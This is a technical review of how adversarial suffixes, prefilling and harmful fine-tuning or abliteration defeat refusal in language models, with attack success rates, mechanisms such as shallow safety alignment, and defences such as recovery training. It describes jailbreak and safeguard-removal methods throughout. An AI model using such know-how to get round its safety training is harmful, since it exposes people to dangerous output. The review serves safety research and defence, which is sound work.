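Many current models have no bias at the end of the MLP, so other weights must supply the extra vector $d$. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) identifies these weights for several architectures. In Llama and Falcon models, a rank-one update to the MLP's last matrix can produce $d$. The update is $d\,y^\top/\lVert y\rVert^2$, where $y$ is the vector entering that matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the active MLPs can share the change.

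Google's Gemma models are harder to handle, because they normalise the MLP's output and then multiply each entry by a learned scale. The update has to change each scale by the corresponding entry of $d$ divided by that of the normalised output. If $d$ has an entry of 0.5 where the output has 0.001, the scale must change by 500. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore also derived a more stable version that makes most of the correction in the last weight matrix and leaves only a small remainder for the scales.

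Goldwaser and colleagues proved that an exact update can be impossible if a model normalises the MLP's output and the normalisation's scales can't change. Normalisation limits the length of the MLP's output, and the shift from attention can be longer than any correction within that limit. They say no model in practical use has this design.

The researchers tested the equivalence on five writing prompts, including one asking for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot. The original Gemma 3 1B received the prompt. The updated model received no context, but its weights reproduced the effect of the prompt and of the answer written so far. The researchers recalculated these weights before every new token. When the two models chose different tokens, the researchers recorded the mismatch and made the updated model continue from the original's choice.

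With 32-bit numbers, the two models produced the same token every time. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% of tokens matched, and the more stable version raised this to 100%. For Falcon 7B, all tokens matched in both formats without the more stable version. The equivalence also held on Gemma 3 4B when the context included an image.

These tests confirm that the algebra works on real models despite rounding errors. They don't show that a prompt can be replaced by one fixed change to the weights, because each token got new weights, which the researchers could calculate only after running the original model with the prompt.

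### Turning a prompt into a reusable patch

A fixed weight change that worked like a prompt would have to reproduce the prompt's effect on every token. This is possible with few tokens. In the worked example, if the context shifts the second token, $(0,1)$, by $(1,0)$, the update for this token has a 2 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to the first token's update gives a matrix that works for both. But if there is also a third token, $(1,1)$, which the context shifts by $(0,1)$, the layer's output for it should change by $(1,3)$, and the combined update changes it by $(3,3)$. No single matrix works for all three tokens, because the correct changes for the first two determine the matrix.

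Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the best compromise. They run the model on many examples with and without an instruction, record $a_i$ and $d_i$ for each token $i$, and choose the matrix $M$ that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

$$\min_M \sum_i \lVert M a_i - W d_i\rVert^2, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_i W d_i\, a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

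For the three tokens above, this gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 4/3\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second output is then correct for every token, and the first is wrong by 2/3 for each. The best fixed replacement for the extra vector is the average of the $d_i$. Mazzawi and colleagues point out that this justifies a common way of steering models, in which researchers add the average difference between activations with and without some instruction.

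They also argue that the formula explains why low-rank edits work, since it is a sum of rank-one matrices. That doesn't follow, because a sum of many rank-one matrices can have full rank. The matrix $M$ above has rank two, the highest possible for its size.

The full method fits a patch for each layer in turn, adds it in small steps and penalises large changes. Mazzawi and colleagues tested it on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The table compares the original model's accuracy when the prompt includes the instruction to the patched model's accuracy when it doesn't.

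| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |
| Capital of a given country | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. A patch for rewriting toxic comments removed toxicity about as well as the prompt did, with 6.2% of its output still toxic compared with 6.7% for the prompt, although its rewrites were less similar to the human-written versions. On capital cities, the patch lost about two fifths of the prompt's accuracy, although the paper describes its translation and capital-city results together as highly comparable to prompting. The dictionary patches did much worse when the question's format differed from that of the examples used to make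 the patch.

A patch seems to work best when the instruction is to perform the same operation on every input. It is less reliable when the answer depends on a particular fact, perhaps because the required shifts then vary more from token to token. Removing refusal might be closer to performing the same operation on every input, since one universal suffix can work on many requests. However, Mazzawi and colleagues didn't test adversarial prompts.

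### What a prompt can't do

Fine-tuning can change how tokens attend to each other, whereas a prompt leaves the attention matrices unchanged. Suppose the model's attention is divided among the tokens of a request in proportion to scores $e_1, e_2, \dots$, whose sum is $Z$. Adding a prompt with a total score of $P$ changes the attention weight on token $k$ from $e_k/Z$ to $e_k/(Z+P)$, so every token's weight shrinks by the same factor. If two tokens had 60% and 40% of the attention and the prompt takes half, they are left with 30% and 20%, and the first still gets 1.5 times as much as the second.

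If $o$ is the original attention output, $\alpha = P/(Z+P)$ the prompt's share of the attention, and $\bar v$ the weighted average of what its tokens contribute, the new output and the resulting shift are

$$(1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,\bar v, \qquad d = \alpha\,(\bar v - o)$$

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give a theory of the limits of ordinary prompts, soft prompts (free vectors at the input) and prefix-tuning, which inserts free vectors into the attention part of every layer. None of these methods can change how much attention the content tokens receive relative to one another, and they can only push an attention layer's output in a fixed direction. Petrov and colleagues therefore conclude that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

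These limits are looser in a whole model than in one layer. Relative attention among the content tokens stays fixed only if their vectors stay the same, and after the first layer a prompt may already have changed them. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more. The paper also notes that the push depends on the attending token. The direction of $\bar v$ is fixed only when there is a single prompt token, because with several it is a mixture whose proportions vary.

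The position of the prompt matters too. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a prompt placed before the content has the same effect as some prefix inserted at every layer, so any limit on prefixes also applies to such prompts. The proof relies on the fact that the prompt's tokens can't attend to the content after them. An adversarial suffix comes after the request and can attend to it, so the vectors at the suffix's positions, and therefore its effect, can vary with the request. This means a suffix isn't equivalent to a fixed prefix. But it can't change the vectors of the request's tokens, so it can only influence the template and the answer.

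Text prompts are more restricted still. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced that method, found that performance dropped significantly when researchers optimised only the input vectors instead of vectors at every layer. It ranks ordinary text prompts below both. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that text prompts of limited length can't make a fixed model give every possible set of answers to certain sets of questions. Counting gives a sense of why. There are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, but 300 yes-or-no questions have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible sets of answers, so some sets have no suffix that produces them.

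This is no obstacle for an attacker who only wants the model to comply. Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. But the proof uses transformers specially constructed to encode hard logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that the search is hard on any particular chat model. GCG often finds a good enough suffix without finding the best one.

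They also found that very long prompts tend to make a model give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. The formula for the attention output suggests why, since almost nothing of the original output $o$ is left as $\alpha$ approaches 1. An attacker who wants a useful answer therefore needs a suffix that still lets the request influence the output. Another of their results is that for a prompt to work on new questions, the number of examples used to find it must grow roughly in proportion to its length. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to find universal suffixes of 20 tokens, which happens to be roughly in line with this, but the result leaves out factors that could make the real requirement quite different.

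How much a prompt can do also depends on the model's weights. Yu and colleagues cite several proofs that specially designed transformers can approximate any function in a broad class through prompts alone. But an ordinary model's limits come from what it learned in training. The workshop abstract by Petrov and colleagues states that prompts can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but cannot teach it tasks that need new attention patterns. The abstract of the final version says only that prompts "may not be able to" teach such tasks.

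Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence that it conditions on. Suppose a model has learned that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A long run of heads can move its prediction close to 80%, but no series of flips can make it predict 95%, which would require changing the weights.

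A suffix can overcome refusal despite this limit because an aligned model can usually already produce the harmful answer, and the suffix only has to bring out that ability. Attacks that remove refusal by training on a single prompt suggest that the ability is still there. The limits on prompting would matter more if developers had removed the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning could then teach it again from examples, but a short suffix would have little existing knowledge to bring out.

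### What the equivalence proves about adversarial prompts

For each token the model writes with a suffix in the prompt, some weight change would have produced the same output without the suffix. The same is true of a polite question or a suffix that fails. Because the equivalence holds for any shift $d$, it can't explain why some suffixes remove refusal and others don't, which depends on the particular shifts they cause.

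The equivalence doesn't show where in the model the suffix acts either. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many updates give the same output. They spread theirs across all the layers, but in theory an update to the last layer alone could replace the entire context, though this caused numerical problems in practice. Such an update would reproduce the suffix's effect even if the suffix had suppressed refusal much earlier in the model. The update's rank is also uninformative. Abliteration is a rank-one edit to each matrix too, but every prompt has a rank-one update, whatever its effect.

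Fine-tuning, by contrast, finds a single change for all inputs, and it can alter the attention matrices as well as the MLP. Dherin and colleagues showed that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of implicit weight updates that has the form of gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra, since any series of additions to the weights can be written that way with a suitable loss at each step.

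Their experimental evidence is more informative. They gave a small transformer a series of solved regression problems as its prompt, and separately fine-tuned its MLP on the same problems. Both reduced the error on new problems in similar ways, and the prompt's implicit weight changes pointed in a similar direction to those from fine-tuning. But that prompt was itself a set of training examples, so fine-tuning on the same examples was an obvious comparison. A GCG suffix contains no examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, and the experiment is not evidence that its implicit updates would resemble those from fine-tuning on such examples.

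Researchers could use Mazzawi and colleagues' method to fit one reusable patch to a suffix's effect over many harmful requests, then apply the patch to new requests without the suffix. If the model complied and still worked normally on harmless requests, the suffix's effect would be close to that of a fixed weight change. Researchers could then compare the patch with the change that fine-tuning makes to the same matrices. If the patch failed, the suffix might depend on shifts that vary too much between requests for any fixed change to reproduce. The failure could also come from the fitting method, as the results on capital cities suggest.

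## Do both attacks succeed because safety training reaches only the first few words?

Suffixes and fine-tuning could exploit the same weakness even if no fixed weight change reproduces a suffix's effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, which they call shallow safety alignment. If refusal depends on those tokens, any attack that changes them, through the prompt or the weights, should prevent refusal. There is strong evidence that the first few tokens matter, but suffixes and fine-tuning on harmful data both seem to do more than change them.

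### A refusal that depends on its opening

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose that, before safety training, a model produces the first token of a harmful response with probability 0.8, and the rest, given that token, with probability 0.9. The probability of the full response is then 0.72. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But an attacker who can supply the first token still gets the rest with probability 0.9.

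Aligned models rely on stock openings when they refuse. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then tested base models, which have had no safety training, by starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma 7B base model. With "I apologize" alone, about 14% of answers were still harmful. These models had evidently learned in pretraining to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening likely.

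To see whether it does this, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model along the same harmful answers, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written. At each position $k$ they measured the divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar fall on Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. Safety training therefore changes later predictions too, but much less than early ones.

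Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, training rarely covers what should follow a harmful opening.

### Training models to recover

The most direct way to exploit a shallow refusal is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer and the model continues it. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial services have allowed it. Attackers using GCG instead try to make the model likely to produce a compliant opening itself. Others vary the sampling settings and generate many answers until one does not begin with a refusal.

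If shallow alignment causes these weaknesses, deeper alignment should reduce them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model learned to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

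The number $k$ was 0 half the time and otherwise a random number between 1 and 100. The second term, with weight $1-\alpha$, preserves the model's original answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. This recovery training greatly increased the divergence at later tokens but hardly affected general helpfulness. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Original model | After recovery training |
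|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests published with GCG | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recovery training reduced the success of every attack, which supports the hypothesis. But on the same requests, it nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks and only halved GCG's success rate. If a suffix only produced a compliant opening, the model should have recovered about as well as it did from a prefilled one. A suffix stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it while generating every later token, so it may keep weakening refusal after the opening. The comparison isn't exact, because the GCG figures come from the best three of ten searches and the two tests used different system prompts.

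### Constraining the first tokens during fine-tuning

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data produced large early gradients too. After ten steps on a dataset of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 22.1%, compared with 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that an aligned model is likely to open with a friendly phrase, while the training examples go straight to the answer. Fitting these examples takes large changes at the positions where refusals begin, which may disrupt the refusals.

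They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how far each token's probability can move from its value in the original model $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter limit at position $t$. The gradient explains how the limit works. It is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient at each token, multiplied by

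$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The two models are identical at the start of training, so the logarithm is 0 and $w_t = 1$. If training makes a token 7.4 times as likely, the logarithm rises to 2. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight then falls to 0.04 and the token's probability almost stops rising, while with $\beta_t = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.90. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

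They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because a few large steps at the start could break refusal before the constraint takes effect. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama 2 7B with and without this warm-up.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up | Recovery-trained model, ordinary loss |
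|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

The constraint matters most against harmful data. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ at every position, the rate for harmful examples was 86.2%. Tightening the limit on just the first five tokens reduced it to 4.6%, which is good evidence that this attack normally works by changing how the model begins its response. A tight limit at every position reduced the rate further, to 0.5%, but the model then learned less from ordinary data. The loss was small for summaries and database queries but large for mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, the model solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 25.5% before training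 and 37.4% when only the early tokens had a tight limit.

For the dialogue summaries, warm-up produced nearly all of the improvement, and the constraint alone had almost no effect. This fits the idea that harmless data weakens refusal through a few large early steps, but it means the improvement there isn't evidence that the constraint helps.

The two interventions address different attacks. Recovery training left the model open to harmful fine-tuning, which had a success rate of 55.2%. The constrained loss preserves the original opening of the model's responses, so there is no reason to expect it to make the model more resistant to prefilling or suffixes. Combining the two didn't consistently beat the constrained loss alone. The constrained loss also helps only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, since anyone with open weights can use the ordinary loss.

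### Why later positions change less

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason for shallow alignment. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training has little left to correct. When a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the loss pushes up that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to $1-p$. A token with probability 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, and one with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01.

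Their theorem assumes that after some position the base model predicts every further token almost with certainty, and shows that training leaves those positions nearly unchanged. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probability rose sharply after the first tokens. Lyu and colleagues present this as support for a softer version of the assumption, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the push from training is still 0.5, so the effect should be much weaker than in the theorem. The theorem also limits the learning rate so that the weights can move only a short distance in total, which by itself restricts how much any position can change.

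Bach and colleagues call the problem incomplete learning. They argue that the training signal weakens as the answer goes on, because later tokens depend on longer contexts and early tokens influence everything that follows. The point about longer contexts is doubtful, since a transformer processes every position through the same layers with the same weights.

As a sign of incomplete learning, they count base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful openings there were about 45 of these at early positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation and formatting. The count is a weak indicator because probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must each assign some tokens a higher probability than the other does. It was also lower at the later positions, where learning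 is supposed to be least complete.

Their intervention on Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. As the model generated text, they penalised tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the base and safety-trained models' scores. This amplified whatever safety training had changed. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most ordinary tests. Safety training had apparently moved the model's predictions after a harmful opening in the right direction, but not far enough to stop the attack reliably.

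### Attacks on deepened models

Later experiments confirm that recovery training works against harmful openings of the lengths it covers, but show that it works less well against longer ones. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to recover from harmful openings of 50 tokens. The model then complied with 3.8% of requests after a 25-token opening and 20.9% after a 100-token one. A model trained only on plain refusals complied with 75.3% and 84.3%, respectively.

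They also tested harmful text that begins partway through a refusal. The recovery-trained model complied in 18% to 34% of these cases. Training on interruptions at random points reduced this to between 3% and 6%. A model can therefore learn to recover from harmful text near the start of an answer without learning to recover from it later in the answer.

Bach and colleagues retested recovery training on the same model and found that GCG succeeded on only 1.6% of requests, compared with the 18% to 19% that Qi and colleagues reported. Some of the gap may exist because Qi and colleagues selected their most successful searches. GCG's results also varied widely. On the original model, its success rate averaged 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points.

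In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) proposed a rival defence and tested much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B still refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the original model almost never refused. But recovery training did not protect Gemma from AutoDAN's readable prompts, which succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the original. If those prompts worked only by changing the opening, recovery training should have helped.

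The added depth was also fragile. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token prefilled opening from 90% to 10%. By contrast, Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama 2 withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original, but they tested plain requests with no prefilled opening. Harmless fine-tuning may erase a model's ability to recover and still leave its usual refusals in place.

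Zhang and colleagues' defence provides some of the best evidence that refusal depends on position. They inserted the chat template's marker for the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. With the marker inserted after 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the marker, but over 95% of the time with it, even after 500. These models could still recognise the harm and refuse, but usually did so only after the marker that normally begins an answer.

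### The same opening by different routes

Two fine-tuned models can both stop refusing at the start and differ in what they do if the refusal is put back. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, separate the two effects. If $H$ is a harmful answer and $R$ a refusal opening, then for a harmful request

$$P(H) = P(H \mid R)\,P(R) + P(H \mid \text{not } R)\,\big(1-P(R)\big)$$

They measured the conditional probabilities on Llama 3 8B by supplying the openings themselves.

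| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers | Refusal openings | Harmful after a refusal opening | Harmful after another opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| Harmless, with agreeable openings | 56% | 13% | 3% | 86.3% |
| Harmless, with an obedient persona | 73% | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% |
| Harmful | 96% | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% |

Without the refusal opening, the unmodified model already gave harmful answers 87% of the time, as the shallow hypothesis predicts. Training on either harmless dataset removed the opening and changed little else. Training on harmful data also taught the model to give harmful answers after a refusal. The formula predicts 75% harmful answers after agreeable openings, but the measured rate was 56%, perhaps because the supplied openings differed from those the model would write.

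Kazdan and colleagues could therefore prevent much of the damage from harmless data by having the original model write the first 15 tokens of each answer. This reduced attack success rates from 37–73% to 10–17%. But in another of their attacks, which used apparently harmless data, 86% of answers still opened with a refusal and 56% of answers were harmful. An opening refusal is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

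*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating fine-tuning on harmful data as relearning how to give harmful responses and fine-tuning on harmless data as removing part of the refusal behaviour.

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, examined the internal representations of Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it on either ten harmful examples or ten examples of an obedient persona. Both versions scored about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness. In the persona version, a direction taken from the original model separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had before fine-tuning. In the version trained on harmful examples, the separation became much weaker after layer 19. The signal may have moved to another direction instead of disappearing, but the two attacks still changed the model differently.

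When the answer was made to begin with a refusal, Leong and colleagues found that both versions had trouble continuing the refusal, and that the persona version almost always went on to give harmful content. In Kazdan and colleagues' test, the persona model did so only 5% of the time. The two studies used different models and training data, so harmless data may affect only the opening in some cases and the whole answer in others. Researchers could test suffixes the same way, by starting the answer with a refusal while the suffix is in the prompt and checking whether the model still complies.

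### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which gives it more text in which to detect harm. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that reasoning consistently helped against attacks on the start of the response, though by only 5.8% against the strongest version. Against attacks in the prompt, the benefit of reasoning varied with the model and dataset. Attacks on the start of the response still worked well on DeepSeek V3.2 and two Gemini 3 models.

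Reasoning doesn't remove the weakness, because an attacker can redirect the reasoning too. In most of the models tested in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), prefilling reduced the safety of the reasoning more than that of the final answer. Under Bach and colleagues' prefilling attack, Qwen 3 8B gave harmful answers to 369 of 384 requests. Of its answers, 145 included explicit reasoning about safety, and 136 of those were still harmful. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports high attack success rates on Phi-4 reasoning models and concludes that better general reasoning doesn't guarantee safety.

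Training a model to reason about safety may affect its answers beyond the first few words. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that such training kept the divergence from the base model high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model that learned to assess a request before answering also diverged strongly from its base model at every position, but so did an unaligned version that used the same format. Lasting divergence can therefore come from a new answer format and doesn't by itself show that the model is safer.

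## Do prompts and weight changes disable the same internal features?

An adversarial suffix and abliteration both weaken a model's activity along the refusal direction. The effects of fine-tuning are less consistent. Some fine-tuned models keep much of this activity and comply anyway, and others have changed so much that restoring it doesn't bring refusal back.

### The case for a common target

The GCG suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed the same refusal signal that abliteration deletes, so the two attacks should have much the same effect.

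*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) treats prompts and weight changes as nearly interchangeable. It reports that jailbreak prompts reduce the cosine similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction, and it proposes deleting that direction to simulate the worst that a jailbreak could do. Developers could then train a model against this simulated attack without collecting jailbreak prompts.

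Cosine similarity with the refusal direction can fall even if the component along it hasn't shrunk, because the measure also depends on everything else in the residual stream. If the stream has length 5 and a component of 3 along that direction, the similarity is 0.6. If a jailbreak adds other content and the length grows to 10, the similarity falls to 0.3 although the component is still 3. This could still weaken refusal, since layers normalise the stream before processing it, but the prompt would have weakened it without reducing the component.

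Some prompt attacks don't lower the refusal signal by either measure. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR's prompts made Llama 3.1 8B comply while this signal was active. It is therefore plausible that suffixes and abliteration share a target, but not that prompt attacks in general do.

### Three weight attacks on the same models

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested whether different weight attacks cause the same internal failure. It applied abliteration, supervised fine-tuning and reward training to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning used 64 harmful requests with compliant answers. Reward training followed the HarmRLVR method and used 64 harmful requests without answers. All three attacks raised the harmfulness score close to the maximum of 5 on two standard sets of harmful requests.

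The attacks had very different side effects. The table shows results from a separate test of harmful requests, a set of mathematics problems, and a test of whether the model answers questions about things that don't exist as if they were real.

| Model | Version | Harmful requests answered | Mathematics problems solved | Nonexistent things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 23.6% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
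| Qwen 2.5 7B | Abliteration | 68.7% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reward training | 74.4% | 83.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 23.3% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliteration | 77.6% | 77.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward training | 80.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 2.4% | 98.3% |

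On this separate test, the supervised Llama answered far fewer harmful requests than the other attacked versions, although their harmfulness scores had been nearly equal. It had also lost almost all of its ability to solve mathematics problems, so its differences from the others may come from general damage to the model.

Kabir and Tiganj next asked the models to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain actionable harmful guidance. Kabir and Tiganj took each judgement from the probabilities of the labelled options, so a badly formatted answer couldn't affect it. The reward-trained models gave nearly the same judgements as the originals, even though they complied with such requests when asked directly. The supervised models' judgements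 collapsed. Abliteration had little effect on Llama's judgements and a moderate effect on Qwen's.

In another test, the prompt told the model to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. The reward-trained Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, and the reward-trained Llama's fell from 5.0 to 2.7. Kabir and Tiganj say the supervised models barely responded to this instruction. That fits the supervised Qwen, whose score fell from 4.8 to 4.1, but not the supervised Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5. This was a slightly larger drop than the reward-trained Llama's, even though the supervised Llama's explicit safety judgements had collapsed. It may have recovered some ability to refuse, or it may have given confused answers to the longer prompt that the judge scored as less harmful.

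The researchers also ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model and compared which requests had similar activations. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning changed the models most and reward training changed them least, mostly in their later layers. Reward training on eight examples from a single category, such as deception or security risks, made models harmful across 16 categories. Models trained this way on different categories had activations that resembled one another more than they resembled the original model's.

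### Restoring the refusal direction

The most direct test of a feature's role is to restore it in the attacked model. Let $v$ be the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, $h$ the original model's activation on a request, and $h'$ the attacked model's activation on the same request. Kabir and Tiganj replaced $h'$ with

$$h'_{\text{patched}} = h' + \lambda\,(v^\top h - v^\top h')\,v$$

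With $\lambda = 1$, the patch restores the original component along $v$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the component was 4 in the original model and 1 in the attacked one, the patch adds 3. The researchers tried different layers and values of $\lambda$, and used random directions as a control.

Restoring the direction strongly repaired the abliterated models, partly repaired the reward-trained ones and had almost no effect on the supervised ones. The abliteration result mainly confirms that the test works, since abliteration had removed exactly this direction. Reward training had left much more of the refusal signal in place than supervised fine-tuning, so there was less to restore. The reward-trained models seem to have complied mostly because their later layers responded differently to the signal.

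The size of the repair should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers reported the best result over all the settings they tried, including values of $\lambda$ above 1, which push the signal beyond its original level. Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so a repair that needs a large $\lambda$ doesn't show that the attack worked by suppressing the signal.

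The experiment has other limits, most of which Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge. They tested two fairly small models and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 100 times that for reward training, so some of the damage may come from larger training steps rather than from learning to imitate harmful answers. The patch requires the original model's activations on each request, so it is a diagnostic test and not a practical defence. They compared only weight attacks, so the results can't show whether an adversarial suffix resembles any of them.

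### Where fine-tuning interrupts refusal

Leong and colleagues traced how Llama 2 7B turns signs of harm into a refusal. They took pairs of requests that differed only in a few harmful words, copied activations from the harmful version into the harmless one, and measured how much this restored the refusal. Information about the harmful words reached the start of the template text that follows the request at around layer 10, and the end of that text at around layer 14. Later layers turned it into a refusal.

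Both fine-tuning attacks left the early part of this process working, since the harm signal faded only after layer 19 in the version trained on harmful examples and didn't fade in the persona version. At layers 14 to 16, a simple classifier built from the original model's activations could still recognise harmful requests in both attacked versions. A GCG suffix seems to interfere earlier, while the template tokens are collecting information from the request, because blocking those tokens' attention to the suffix disables the attack. The evidence on suffixes comes from other models, though, so the difference in timing needs a test on a single model.

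Leong and colleagues also examined how each layer affected the first word of the answer, by converting the output of each attention and MLP block directly into scores for the tokens it made more likely. After training on harmful examples, MLPs between about layers 18 and 23 boosted refusal words much less, roughly where the harm signal began to fade. After the persona training, these MLPs behaved much as before, but attention in the upper layers and the final MLP boosted compliant openings enough to outweigh the refusal.

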